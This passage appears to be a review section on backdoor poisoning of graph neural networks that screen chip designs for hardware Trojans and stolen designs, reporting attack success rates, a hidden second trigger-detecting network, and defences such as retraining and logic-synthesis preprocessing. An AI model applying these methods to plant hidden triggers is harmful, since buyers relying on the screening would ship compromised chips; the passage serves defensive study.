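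The attack did better against a model that detects stolen designs by comparing pairs of circuits. With 20% of the training graphs poisoned and triggers 20% the size of the circuit, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy were both 100%. The data set's 2,701 pairs come from only three basic designs, however.

A dishonest trainer can also avoid the loss of accuracy by adding a second network. Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, train one network honestly and another to recognise the trigger. The combined model flags a Trojan only if the first network detects one and the second detects no trigger. With half-size triggers, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy did not fall. However, a buyer who specified the model's design might notice the extra network.

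Retraining on clean designs removed the PoisonedGNN backdoor from two of three models, but only when it repeated the full original training, and a buyer who could do that would have little need for an outside trainer.

A simpler defence is for the buyer to run standard chip-design software on the circuit before screening it. This software simplifies circuits before manufacture and deletes the redundant inversions that form the trigger, so the finished chip contains the Trojan but not the trigger. Running it before screening removes the trigger from the model's input too. Alrahis and colleagues acknowledge this countermeasure and suggest that triggers with conditional statements might survive it, but they have not tested such triggers.
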